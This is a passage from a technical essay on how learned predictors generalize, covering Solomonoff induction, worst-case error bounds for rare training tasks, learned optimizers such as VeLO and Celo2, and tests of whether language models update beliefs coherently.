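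Even the most successful tests used simple functions of a known kind. In every task on the sphere, outputs depend linearly on inputs, so a network trained on a cap only has to find new coefficients, not a new kind of function. Goddard and colleagues point out that when earlier researchers changed the relationship between inputs and outputs after training, transformers largely failed, even if they had trained on a variety of tasks.

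## Rare tasks and the price of approximate learning

If transformers fail when the kind of function changes, the obvious remedy is to train them on more kinds. The broadest task distribution in the theory includes every pattern that a computer program can generate, so a perfect learner trained on it would have a prior that covers all of these patterns. But no computer can run the perfect learner, and an imperfect one can do very well on average while failing on tasks that were rare in training.

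### Every program at once

Ray Solomonoff proposed the ideal in 1964. Solomonoff induction is a Bayesian mixture predictor that treats every program for a universal computer (one that can run any program) as a possible explanation of the data. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. This is also the chance of writing that program by accident with ℓ flips of a fair coin. The probability of a sequence x is therefore the chance that a computer running random bits will print something that begins with x:

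M(x) = Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x. The probability that the symbol a comes next is M(xa)/M(x). In effect, the predictor discards every program that has printed something wrong and lets the rest vote by weight.

Suppose only two programs fit the history 01010101. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints 01 four times, then only ones. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, so the next bit is 0 with probability 32/33, or 0.97. The coin-counting rule would give 0.50. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any history, but the very long ones carry little weight.

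Solomonoff also proved a limit on the predictor's total error, where the error at each step is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible symbol. If a computable source μ generates the data, the expected total over all future steps is at most K(μ) ln 2, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that source. For a source with a 1,000-bit shortest program, the expected total is at most 693, which averages less than 0.0007 per step over a million steps. When the source is a fixed sequence with no randomness, the predictor makes fewer than K(μ) mistakes and is always right after the last one, according to *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024). Solomonoff's limit holds because any mixture's extra loss on a task of weight w is at most log₂(1/w) bits, which is also why mixtures adapt quickly.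 Here w is about 2^(−K(μ)), so the extra loss is at most about K(μ) bits.

### Why no computer can run it

A computer can never finish the sum, because some programs run forever without printing anything more and no general method can identify all of them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces a deeper obstacle to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can calculate the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and print the bit with the lower probability, or either one if they are tied. The predictor therefore never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. Its loss is at least one bit per step forever, while someone who knew the program would have no loss.

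Applied to the coin-counting rule, with ties going to heads, this recipe produces heads, tails, heads, tails and so on. Putnam's argument therefore constructs against the rule the same alternating sequence that the rule could not detect.

Every trained network is a predictor that a computer can run, so some computable sequence defeats it in the same way. The program that generates this sequence contains a copy of the network, so for a large network the program may be extremely long, and the sequence may never come up in practice. Still, no trained network is universal in the strict sense, however broad its training.

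One can compute approximations that eventually converge on Solomonoff's predictions, but nobody can tell how close a given approximation is, and Sterkenburg points out that further computation can even make it temporarily worse. Wherever the computation stops, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, so Putnam's argument still works against it. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate the ideal means little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Any computable predictor would count as an approximation, given a suitable choice of universal computer and of limits on its running time.

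This seems a fair criticism of the theory as a guide to building predictors. It doesn't settle how much a network gains in practice from a very broad task distribution.

### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, which move a pointer along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, jump to another part of the program, or print. Each program could run for at most 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print 256 symbols. They proved that the distribution of outputs approaches Solomonoff's as such limits grow.

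Most random programs print little of interest. By choosing instructions in more promising combinations, the researchers increased the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They proved that this kind of adjustment keeps the mixture universal in the limit, provided that every program keeps some chance of appearing. But the adjustment can still greatly change the weight of any particular task, which matters a lot when learning is imperfect.

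Solomonoff's raw probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one because some programs stop printing. If the sequence continues, an agent that sold bets on the next symbol at those prices would be open to a Dutch book. Grau-Moya and colleagues avoided the problem by training towards rescaled probabilities that add up to one.

They trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes. Four were recurrent networks, which update a memory at each step: a plain version, one with an added stack for storing symbols, one with an added tape, and the LSTM. The fifth was the transformer. All were small by current standards, and the largest transformer had only six layers. Training took 500,000 updates on batches of 128 sequences.

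Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on a narrower family, variable-order Markov sources, for which an exact answer is available. In these sources, the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, and the number of bits that matter depends on their values. For example, after a 0 the next bit might be 1 with probability 0.9, while after a 1 the probability also depends on the bit before it. They generated the sources at random, with rules that could depend on up to 24 previous bits. An algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture over all such sources.

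On 6,000 new sequences of 256 bits, the large transformer and the large LSTM matched the exact algorithm, and the transformer's predictions were nearly identical to the algorithm's even on an individual sequence. This test is much harder than predicting coins with an unknown bias, because a good predictor has to infer the source's structure as well as its probabilities. The result is strong evidence that training can amortize Bayesian prediction over a rich family of tasks.

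The evidence from random programs is weaker. All the networks had a lower loss than a benchmark calculated from the length of the program behind each output, even though they had no access to those programs. But the benchmark is a loose upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss, so beating it doesn't show how close a network came to the ideal. The networks did worse on the output of longer programs, as expected.

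The researchers then took networks trained only on random programs and tested them on 15 tasks of a different kind, including arithmetic and reversing a string of symbols. The transformers were somewhat more accurate than random guessing. On the Markov sources, LSTMs trained on random programs transferred best. Broad training had taught the networks something they could reuse on other tasks, though they were far from universal.

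Large language models provide indirect evidence that broad training helps. A good predictor can compress data by giving likely sequences short codes. Genewein and colleagues report that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on text, compressed patches of images to 48.0% of their original size and speech recordings to 21.0%. The standard formats did worse, with PNG compressing the images to 61.7% and FLAC the speech to 30.3%. Those figures leave out the size of the model, and counting it would make Chinchilla a very inefficient way to store the one gigabyte of data in the test. Networks of up to 20 million parameters did not transfer to kinds of data missing from their training, even when they had been trained on both text and images.

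However, good compression doesn't show that a model weights explanations as Solomonoff proposed. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that any sufficiently general predictor should exploit visible regularities, so low loss is compatible with Solomonoff induction but isn't specific evidence for it.

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained the networks on sequences of 256 steps, then tested them on sequences of 1,024 steps from the same sources. On the Markov sources, the exact algorithm has no difficulty with the longer sequences. The LSTMs got somewhat worse, and the transformers failed badly, probably because a transformer labels each symbol with its position and positions beyond 256 never occurred in training. A transformer could therefore match the Bayesian mixture almost perfectly within the training range without having learned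 a procedure that works at any length.

### What a small average error can hide

Even on sequences of the right length, a network only approximates the ideal mixture. In a footnote, Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that its errors at each step would be added to Solomonoff's limit. That helps if we know how large the errors are on a given task, but training controls only their average over all tasks.

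Li and Teng worked out what that average guarantees for a single task. Let η be the network's average excess loss over a whole sequence, in bits, compared with the exact mixture. This is the divergence term in the earlier derivation, where perfect training brings it to zero. For a task with weight w in training, they proved that the total squared error is at most

1.10 × [log₂(1/w) + η/w].

The first term is the familiar cost of identifying the task, and the second is the price of approximation. A task with weight w contributes only w times its own excess loss to the average, so an average of η leaves room for an excess of roughly η/w on that task. With η at 0.01 bits, which would be an excellent result for a whole sequence, the terms are:

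| Weight of the task in training (w) | log₂(1/w) | η/w |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | about 10 |
| 1/1,048,576 (2⁻²⁰) | 20 | about 10,500 |

Approximation barely changes the total for the common task. It roughly doubles the total for a task that makes up a thousandth of training, and it accounts for almost all of the total for one that makes up a millionth.

The squared error at one step can't exceed 2, which is the score for being certain of the wrong symbol. An error of 10,500 therefore requires a sequence of at least 5,243 steps. Over 256 steps the error can be at most 512, which would mean being certain of the wrong symbol at every step.

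### Building a predictor that fails on one task

An upper limit might be far too pessimistic, so Li and Teng also showed that errors of this size are possible. A small artificial example illustrates their construction. It has 2²⁰ equally common tasks, each of which prints its own 20-bit code and then zeros forever. The exact mixture can't predict the code, so it gives each of the first 20 bits a probability of one half. Its squared error is 0.5 per bit, or 10 in total. After that, it predicts zeros with certainty and makes no further errors.

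The construction spoils this predictor for a single task:

1. Choose one task and its code. The code appears in only one training sequence in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.
2. Copy the exact mixture's predictions everywhere except in the N steps that follow the chosen code. At those steps, give 0 and 1 equal probability.
3. Calculate the cost in training. Each altered prediction costs one bit, but only when the chosen code has appeared, so the average loss rises by N/2²⁰ bits. With a budget of 0.01 bits, N can be as large as 10,485.
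4. Calculate the damage on the chosen task. The code now appears every time, and each altered prediction adds 0.5 to the squared error. The total rises from 10 to about 5,250.

The general proof uses the same steps. It starts with any opening that one particular task always produces but to which the mixture assigns a very small probability q. Changing N predictions after that opening adds at most qN bits to the average loss and N/2 to the error on that task, so a gap of η allows an error of about η/(2q).

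Li and Teng then proved that the universal mixture contains infinitely many tasks of this kind. They considered strings of m ones, a zero and m further bits. There are 2^m such strings but fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so at least one string needs a program of m bits or more. If a task prints that string followed by zeros, its opening is about as improbable as the task itself. The possible error on such tasks is of the order of η × 2^K, where K is the length of the task's shortest program in bits, so each extra bit doubles the possible error.

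The spoiled predictor is still coherent, since its probabilities for the next bit always add up to one. But someone who knew the chosen task could repeatedly buy tickets for 0.50 that pay 1 if the next bit is zero, and win every time for thousands of steps.

The extra error is very small on average. Li and Teng proved that if test tasks appear as often as they did in training, approximation adds at most η ln 2 to the average squared error, which is about 0.007 when η is 0.01. In the artificial world, an extra error of about 5,240 on one task in 2²⁰ adds about 0.005 to the average. A benchmark that sampled tasks in the same proportions would need roughly a million of them to be likely to include the bad one.

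Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can perform so well on benchmarks and so poorly in unusual cases. The explanation is plausible, since the theorem proves that approximation alone can produce such a contrast, but other causes, such as tasks missing from training altogether, could also produce it.

Shorter sequences limit the error on any one task, but they also reduce how much that error adds to the average loss. With sequences of 256 bits, a predictor that guessed at random for the 236 bits after the code would have an extra error of 118 on that task. This would raise the average loss by only 0.0002 bits, so a gap of 0.01 bits could include 44 such failures.

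### Adding rare tasks to the training data

A third theorem covers the cases between a single task and the whole training distribution. Suppose that no task is more than C times as common in testing as it was in training. Li and Teng proved that the network's average squared error then exceeds that of the best predictor for the test distribution by at most

ln 2 × (√log₂C + √(Cη))²,

which is of the order of log C + Cη. With η = 0.01, the limit is about 0.007 when the two distributions are the same and 8.9 when C is 100. When testing consists entirely of one task that made up 2⁻²⁰ of training, C is 2²⁰ and the limit is about 7,900.

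For a group of rare tasks, the limit depends on their combined weight. If testing covers a family of 1,024 equally common tasks that each had a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the family's total weight was 2⁻¹⁰, so C is 1,024 and the limit falls to about 28. This supports the argument that a few general rules can cover many situations, since a family can be common even if every member is rare. But the limit of 28 applies to the family's average error, so one member could again have a large error.

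A developer can therefore protect an important family by adding it to the training data. If it makes up a fraction λ of the new mixture, C is at most 1/λ, however rare the family used to be. Giving 1% of training to the task that had a weight of 2⁻²⁰ would reduce the limit on its excess error from about 7,900 to 8.9. On the original tasks, which now make up 99% of training, the limit would be about 0.03. This is the same remedy as giving the restricted coin learner one unusual coin in every hundred, but here it protects against imperfect learning.

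The calculation assumes that the network comes as close to the new mixture as to the old one, with η still at 0.01. A network with limited capacity might not, especially if the added tasks are hard. Li and Teng apply the same theorem to fine-tuning, which trains a finished network further to adapt it to new tasks. If the developer keeps some of the original data, giving the new tasks a larger share tightens the guarantee for them and loosens it for the old ones.

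They also use the theorem to support Grau-Moya and colleagues' proposal to combine real data with the output of random programs, since random programs alone may give almost no weight to tasks people care about. The choice of programming language also matters. If changing the language can change a program's length by up to c bits, C can be as large as 4^c, so a difference of ten bits allows a C of about a million. Solomonoff's theory treats such differences as a constant that becomes negligible over long sequences, but for an approximate learner they could turn a small error into an enormous one.

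No finite C covers a task with zero weight in training, so the theorem gives no guarantee at all for such tasks.

Another option is to change what training rewards. If the developer can sort the training tasks into categories, they can train the network to minimize the excess loss in the worst category instead of the overall average. The guarantee for each category then depends on the network's gap in that category, without dividing by the category's weight, and the network doesn't need the category labels during use. Alternatively, training could penalize the square of a sequence's total loss, so that large failures count for more. This replaces η/w with its square root and adds a term that grows slowly with the length of the sequence. A figure of 10,500 would become about 100, but the two aren't directly comparable because η then measures the gap in a different loss. Li and Teng proved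 these results but did not test either method on real networks.

A network trained on a finite sample may also give zero probability to an event that never appeared in it, which makes its log loss infinite if that event occurs. Li and Teng show that the part of the expected squared error due to limited data, by contrast, shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. But the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest sequence. If that probability is one in a million, the guarantee means little until there are around a trillion training sequences. Real networks may need far fewer, since the proof doesn't assume that they generalize from one sequence to another.

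### From the worst case to real networks

The theorems describe the worst predictor with a given average gap, and gradient descent may never produce it. The spoiled predictor in the artificial world has learned from a million other codes that zeros follow, but ignores this for one code only. A real network uses the same weights for every task, so what it learns from common tasks would probably carry over to the rare one. The networks that beat the exact Bayesian predictor on tasks outside their training range show how much this can help.

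The worst case is more realistic when a rare task has nothing in common with the others. Suppose each code were followed by its own arbitrary string of bits instead of zeros. Learning a million strings would not help predict the next, as with people's birthdays, and a network with too little capacity or training would tend to learn the rarest ones worst. Whether η/w describes actual errors therefore depends on how much structure the tasks share.

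Researchers could measure this by training networks on artificial tasks with known weights, from 1/8 down to 2⁻²⁰, and plotting the excess error on each task against its weight w. If the error grew in proportion to 1/w, the worst case would be a good guide to practice. If it grew much more slowly when the tasks shared a rule, that would favour the view that training can produce a general procedure. Researchers could not do the same for a large language model, because nobody can write down its training mixture.

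The theorems also concern prediction, not choice. Squared error treats all mistakes of the same size alike, but their consequences can differ greatly. Suppose an agent can pay 1 to insure against a loss of 1,000 that has a probability of 0.002. The insurance is worth buying because the expected loss is 2. An agent that put the probability at 0.0005 would expect to lose only 0.50 and would decline, although its squared error is less than 0.00001. In other decisions, a large error in a probability makes no difference because the best option stays the same.

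Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that prediction alone is not enough for acting well in an environment that responds to the agent's actions. One reason is that Li and Teng's results assume that the task produces the data regardless of what the predictor does. An agent's own choices help determine which situations it meets, so a mistake in a common situation can lead it into one that was very rare in training, where its predictions may be much worse.

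## Learned optimizers beyond their training tasks

A learned optimizer is a small neural network that updates the weights of another network, replacing the hand-written formula that optimizers usually use. The most common of these formulas, Adam, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. Each update a learned optimizer makes changes the gradients it receives next, so it is a simple example of a system whose own mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar conditions. In Mittal and colleagues' scheme, learned optimizers are closely related to in-context learning.

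### From gradients to updates

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe the basic design behind several recent learned optimizers. At each training step, the optimizer does the following for every weight:

1. It collects features of the weight's gradient history. These include the current gradient, three running averages that forget the past at different speeds, and the typical size of recent gradients. Other features summarize the row and column of weights that this one belongs to.
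2. It feeds the features into a small network, which outputs a direction d and a magnitude m.
3. It changes the weight by −0.001 × d × e^(0.001m).

The running averages let the network compare recent gradients with older ones. Suppose a weight's gradient has long been 1, then switches to −1. After ten more steps, an average that keeps 90% of its old value per step has fallen to −0.30, while one that keeps 99.9% is still at 0.98. The network can use this difference to detect that the slope has recently reversed. The same small network computes the update for every weight. In one version, it takes 39 features and has 197 adjustable numbers.

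Finding those numbers requires one training process inside another. In the inner process, the optimizer trains an ordinary network on a task for a number of steps. The outer process, called meta-training, adjusts the optimizer so that such runs reach a lower loss. Working backwards through thousands of updates gives very noisy estimates of how an adjustment would affect the loss, so researchers usually try the adjustment and measure the loss instead. For example, if raising one of the optimizer's numbers by 0.01 gives an average loss of 2.30 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 2.34, the estimated slope is (2.30 − 2.34)/0.02 = −2, so meta-training raises the number. In practice, meta-training changes all the numbers at once by random amounts and averages over many trials.

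Long inner runs take a lot of compute, but short ones can favour an optimizer that does worse over long runs. Suppose the error starts at 1. Optimizer A removes 20% of the remaining avoidable error at each step, but its steps are too coarse to get the error below 0.10. Optimizer B removes only 5% per step but can get the error down to 0.01. After 10 steps, A's error is 0.20 and B's is 0.60. After 100 steps, A's is 0.10 and B's is 0.02. Meta-training on 10-step runs would favour A.

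Developers can reduce the computation required by adjusting the optimizer every 50 steps and then continuing the same inner run. A method called persistent evolution strategies corrects the bias that splitting a run this way would otherwise cause. But Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, point out that every new run still begins from a random network, so meta-training spends most of its time on the early stages. Celo2's inner runs, for example, lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps, with lengths spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Only 23% of such runs reach step 1,000, 58% of all the steps fall within the first 500, and no run goes past step 2,000.

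Learned optimizers test generalization more cleanly than language models do. Experimenters know every task used in meta-training, and they can apply the learned update rule to networks of any size or kind because it works weight by weight. They can also compare it with tuned hand-designed optimizers, which are hard to beat. However, the test measures only success, because an optimizer produces no probabilities or rankings of options that could be incoherent.

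### VeLO and the limits of its training tasks

The largest attempt so far is VeLO, an optimizer that Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) meta-trained for about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is a Google chip for machine learning). Moudgil and colleagues put this at about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3. The training tasks covered many kinds of network, including transformers and image classifiers. In VeLO, a larger network takes in statistics about each block of weights and about how much of the run remains, then generates the small network that updates that block. VeLO therefore learned its own schedule of large and small steps, so users don't have to choose a step size.

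On 83 test tasks similar to those in meta-training, VeLO was always faster than Adam with the best of 15 step sizes, and more than four times faster on about half. It also beat a variant of Adam with the best of 1,000 settings on over 85% of the tasks. It did well on some kinds of model missing from meta-training, such as networks that detect objects in photographs.

But it fell behind tuned optimizers on networks with more than about 500 million parameters, or 600 million according to Moudgil and colleagues. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer, even though it used four times as much data per step. Few of its meta-training tasks had used networks even 5% as large as the 500-million-parameter threshold.

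VeLO also had trouble with long runs. Its meta-training had included runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a materials science task, it did far better than a tuned baseline in runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but in runs of 200,000 steps or more it did worse than both the baseline and its own shorter runs. It also did badly at reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. With one training method, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

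Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four larger workloads against five hand-designed optimizers with default settings. After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one of the four. They also scored how quickly each optimizer reached a target on the training data, with 1 meaning the fastest on every workload. Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19. On held-out data, when time was limited, VeLO scored 0.71 and Adam 0.24, possibly because VeLO overfitted the training data less.

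Rezk and colleagues also found that VeLO was sensitive to the one setting it requires, the planned length of the run. Entering 75% of the available steps instead of 100% let it reach one training target it otherwise missed, but made it miss another. They argue that weak generalization undermines the case for spending so much compute on meta-training, because meta-training already finds good solutions to the old tasks and the learned optimizer is therefore only useful on new ones.

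### Small training tasks and a billion-parameter test

In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) cut meta-training to 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). They used only four tasks, in which a tiny network with 32 hidden units classified images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. They varied these tasks by rescaling the network's weights by a random factor, a technique called task augmentation. With a factor of 10, for example, the network begins with the same outputs, but the optimizer receives weights a tenth as large and gradients ten times as large. Celo first learns an update rule, then a separate schedule for scaling the updates.

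The Celo paper scored its learned optimizer on 17 new tasks, including small language models, by dividing the final loss of the best tuned Adam run by Celo's final loss. This ratio averaged 1.20 after dropping the highest and lowest quarters, better than any of 15 hand-designed optimizers, though Celo finished slightly behind Adam in some runs. The version of VeLO in this comparison, which averaged 1.00, was a smaller one meta-trained on the same four tasks as Celo, so the result doesn't show that Celo beats the original VeLO. Every test run lasted 2,000 steps, as long as the longest meta-training runs. The later Celo2 paper reports that Celo fails on large-scale tasks and attributes this to Celo's learned schedule.

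Celo2 learns only the update rule and leaves the schedule and step size to the user. Meta-training on the same four image tasks took 4.5 GPU-hours, about 1/650,000 of the time VeLO needed, ignoring the difference between the chips. Moudgil and colleagues used Celo2 to train language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the largest of which was about a million times the size of the meta-training tasks. Celo2 remained stable and beat both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW, a standard version of Adam.

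It also handled much longer runs. On a 50,000-step image task, 25 times as long as any run in meta-training, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. In reinforcement learning on three Atari games, it roughly matched AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving at a much lower score.

The default version lost narrowly to Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer, on the 124-million-parameter model (a final loss of 3.368 against 3.356). Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam, and its user has to find a good step size; Moudgil and colleagues tried seven for each task. Some of its success on new tasks therefore comes from extra computation to tune it on those tasks, whereas VeLO used the step sizes it had learned to produce.

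Huang and colleagues' method, ELO, improves the meta-training of learned optimizers without changing their design. It saves the inner network at the point where its loss was lowest and starts some later runs from there. Starting from these saved points made meta-training unstable, so the learned optimizer begins by imitating Adam or Muon and gradually switches to reducing the loss by itself. With this training, Celo2 beat AdamW on every task tested and beat Muon on the two smaller language models, but lost to Muon at 1.3 billion parameters.

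### Training on 160 steps and running for 100,000

Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) extended the length of runs further in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*. Their optimizer stores the latest gradient, the average of roughly the two before it, then of the four before those, and so on. Six averages cover 63 steps, and 17 cover 131,071. For each group of weights, a small transformer gives the stored averages positive shares that add up to one. The optimizer combines the averages in those proportions, multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 2, and moves the weights in the opposite direction.

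Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters each, in runs of 160 steps. The learned optimizer then trained BERT-Tiny, a small language model, for 100,000 steps and reached a loss of 3.463, against Adam's 3.810. On a second small language model, its loss after 50,000 steps was 4.250, against Adam's 4.268. In both of the learned optimizer's runs, however, Adam still updated the layers that convert words to and from numbers. When the learned optimizer updated every layer, it did worse than Adam on both models, with losses of 3.889 against 3.815 and 4.299 against 4.268.

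The optimizer beat Adam on all nine graph tasks, which involve classifying items in a network of connections. Gradient descent with momentum, an older method, beat it on two of those tasks and on one of two accuracy measures for an image task. The baselines all used default settings, so these comparisons are easier than the ones Celo2 faced. Still, the optimizer stayed stable for 625 times as many steps as its longest meta-training run, which is impressive.

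That stability is less surprising given the design, because every update combines gradients from the current task and no weight can move by more than twice its largest stored average. The longer history also mattered. With only the 63-step history used in meta-training, the loss on BERT-Tiny was 3.824, slightly worse than Adam's.

### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

An optimizer determines how to reduce a given loss, while a reinforcement-learning rule must also determine what an agent should learn from its experience. In 2022, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reported that attempts to discover such rules with little built-in structure had not yet beaten hand-designed ones. Its solution was to learn one component of a framework in which every algorithm has theoretical guarantees.

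*disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describes a rule that leaves more to learning. The rule controls how agents update their choice of actions and a set of predictions, and meta-training determines what most of those predictions are about. Some anticipated large rewards or how varied the agent's later actions would be.

According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, the version called Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari games, on a scale where 1 matches a human player. This was higher than earlier hand-designed rules scored. The researchers discovered Disco57 using those games, so its success in ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three sets of game environments not used to discover it, is better evidence of generalization. Disco103, a version discovered on a more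 varied set of environments, performed better still. This is good evidence that broader meta-training can improve a procedure and not just stored answers, although every new game still supplied a score to learn from.

### How much comes from built-in structure?

An update rule whose learned step size suits its training tasks can fail badly when the scale changes. Suppose each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size and h is the curvature of the loss. With η = 0.5 and h = 1, the error halves at every step. If h is 5 on a new task, the multiplier is −1.5, and after ten steps the error is about 58 times its starting size. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2022) used this kind of stability analysis to redesign a learned optimizer, which then generalized to tasks far from its meta-training tasks.

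Celo2 normalizes each block of updates by dividing it by the updates' typical size, so multiplying all the network's outputs by 1,000 makes no difference. The network has to learn only the relative sizes and signs of the updates, and the user's step size sets the overall scale. The full Celo2 adds orthogonalization, a step borrowed from Muon that evens out the strength of an update across directions.

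Moudgil and colleagues measured the effect of several choices on a simpler version without orthogonalization. They used it to train the 30-million-parameter language model, retuning the step size each time:

| Version | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.812 |
| Network also outputs a magnitude | 3.900 |
| No normalization of updates | 3.961 |
| 4 hidden units per layer instead of 8 | 4.128 |
| No task augmentation | 4.417 |

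Normalization clearly helped, but task augmentation helped four times as much, which favours learning because augmentation changes only the training tasks. However, the researchers chose that augmentation because they already knew that a good optimizer should work at many scales, so they supplied the same knowledge through both the formula and the training data. Adding normalization only after meta-training gave a loss of 3.992, worse than leaving it out, so normalization apparently works by changing what the network learns.

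The researchers used this table to help choose Celo2's final design, so they had already compared versions on one language-modelling task before testing the larger language models. Those tests were therefore not entirely independent of the design process, even though the larger models were new to the learned network. This objection applies less to the image and Atari tests.

The comparison with Muon best isolates the effect of Celo2's learned part. Moudgil and colleagues gave Celo2 the same scaling factor that Muon uses, so the two differed only in what they orthogonalized. Muon used a simple running average of gradients, and Celo2 used the output of its learned network. Muon's final loss was 3.3564 and Celo2's was 3.3559. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but by the end its learned network had almost no advantage over the running average.

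Learning made more difference in Celo. Replacing its learned update rule with Adam's, while keeping a learned schedule, reduced its score from 1.20 to 1.06. Removing the schedule reduced it to 0.99, and learning the rule and schedule together instead of separately reduced it to 0.89. The combined training used the same tasks and components, but it quickly overfitted to the four tasks. These were all short runs on small networks, where there was less need for structure that prevents instability.

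Built-in structure seems to explain most of the success on very large networks and very long runs. VeLO had far more meta-training than Celo2 and still failed there. Learning has produced useful improvements within that structure, and ELO's results suggest that better meta-training could produce more. A direct test would be to meta-train optimizers with and without normalization on increasingly varied tasks, then compare them on networks with a billion parameters. If the performance gap between them closed as the tasks became more varied, training could replace the structure.

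### What could play this role in choice?

Decisions have some comparable structure. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number leaves its choices under uncertainty unchanged, so a designer could normalize utilities much as Celo2 normalizes updates. A designer could also force probabilities to add to one. These constraints would help keep choices coherent in unfamiliar situations, but they wouldn't determine how likely a new kind of outcome is or how valuable it would be.

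At every step, the gradient shows a learned optimizer how to reduce the loss on the new task. Its user can also try several step sizes and keep the best. Someone deciding whether to accept an irreversible medical treatment has no gradient and can't try both options before choosing. Learned procedures for choice are more likely to generalize as optimizers do where feedback is quick and mistakes do little harm, such as when a program can run and fail safely.

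Choi and colleagues' design suggests a more cautious approach, in which a learned procedure only decides how much weight to give recommendations from trusted sources, which would prevent it from inventing a wild course of action. But the optimizer's sources are gradients computed from the current task, whereas a panel of advisers might all be relying on experience of a different kind of problem.

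## Coherent belief updating in language models

Unlike a learned optimizer, a language model can state probabilities, so a researcher can ask it how likely something is, supply evidence and ask again. Several groups have used this method to test whether training on text has given these models a sound rule for revising beliefs. Some of the tests measure coherence by comparing a model's probabilities only with each other, while others compare them with a known right answer.

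### Forecasts that should not drift

If a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 60% today but expects to put it at 70% tomorrow, today's forecast should already be 70%. A coherent agent can expect its forecast to change, but it can't know in advance whether the forecast will rise or fall.

Coherent updating requires what statisticians call the martingale property. If an agent gives an event probability p now, the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, must also be p. The mixture predictor for the 80% and 20% coins has this property. After one head, it gives heads on the third flip a probability of 0.68. A head on the second flip would raise that to 0.765, and a tail would lower it to 0.50. The predictor also gives heads on the second flip a probability of 0.68, so the average is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.68.

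Tests of language models usually use a stricter version, which compares forecasts for different items in a series. If the order of the items carries no information, the forecast for the next item must equal the forecast for any later one:

P(next item | data so far) = P(item k steps later | data so far).

Someone who thinks a coin is wearing down in a way that will make heads more common violates this equation without being incoherent. So a model that fails the test may not be open to a Dutch book, but its predictions don't suit data whose order doesn't matter.

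*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates the problem with a clinical trial. A drug company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The patients are interchangeable, so the predicted recovery rate should be the same for patient 51 as for patient 100. If the rate climbs as the model fills in results, the model is in effect using its own predictions as evidence.

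They gave models ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-4 a series of 50 coin flips and had them generate more. Most models stayed within the range expected of an exact Bayesian predictor when they generated 25 flips, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but failures were more common when they generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test about symptoms and diseases described in words.

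Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models was not Bayesian. They acknowledged that even a good approximation to Bayesian updating will eventually deviate from it over a long series. A model with a 1% chance of deviating at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Failures on short series are therefore stronger evidence for their conclusion. But the models are all old, and they answered without reasoning step by step.

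### Training away the early drift

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that drift can be temporary. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question 100 times in a single list, with a prompt telling it to draw each answer independently from its own probabilities. They read those probabilities directly from the network at each step. The average probabilities should have been the same throughout the list, but they shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

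The researchers suggest that the earlier answers give the model information about its own uncertainty, and that after several answers it has enough to steady its predictions. Identical answers indicate confidence, while a mixture indicates doubt. Consistent with this, the drift shrank when they began the list with five answers the model had given in separate conversations.

They also trained the model to drift less. They generated many continuations of each list, averaged the model's predictions at a later step, and trained its predictions at an earlier step to match that average. This amortizes the settling period, since the model no longer needs to produce several answers before its probabilities stabilize. The training questions all came from one commonsense benchmark, but drift also decreased on a science benchmark and a general-knowledge benchmark.

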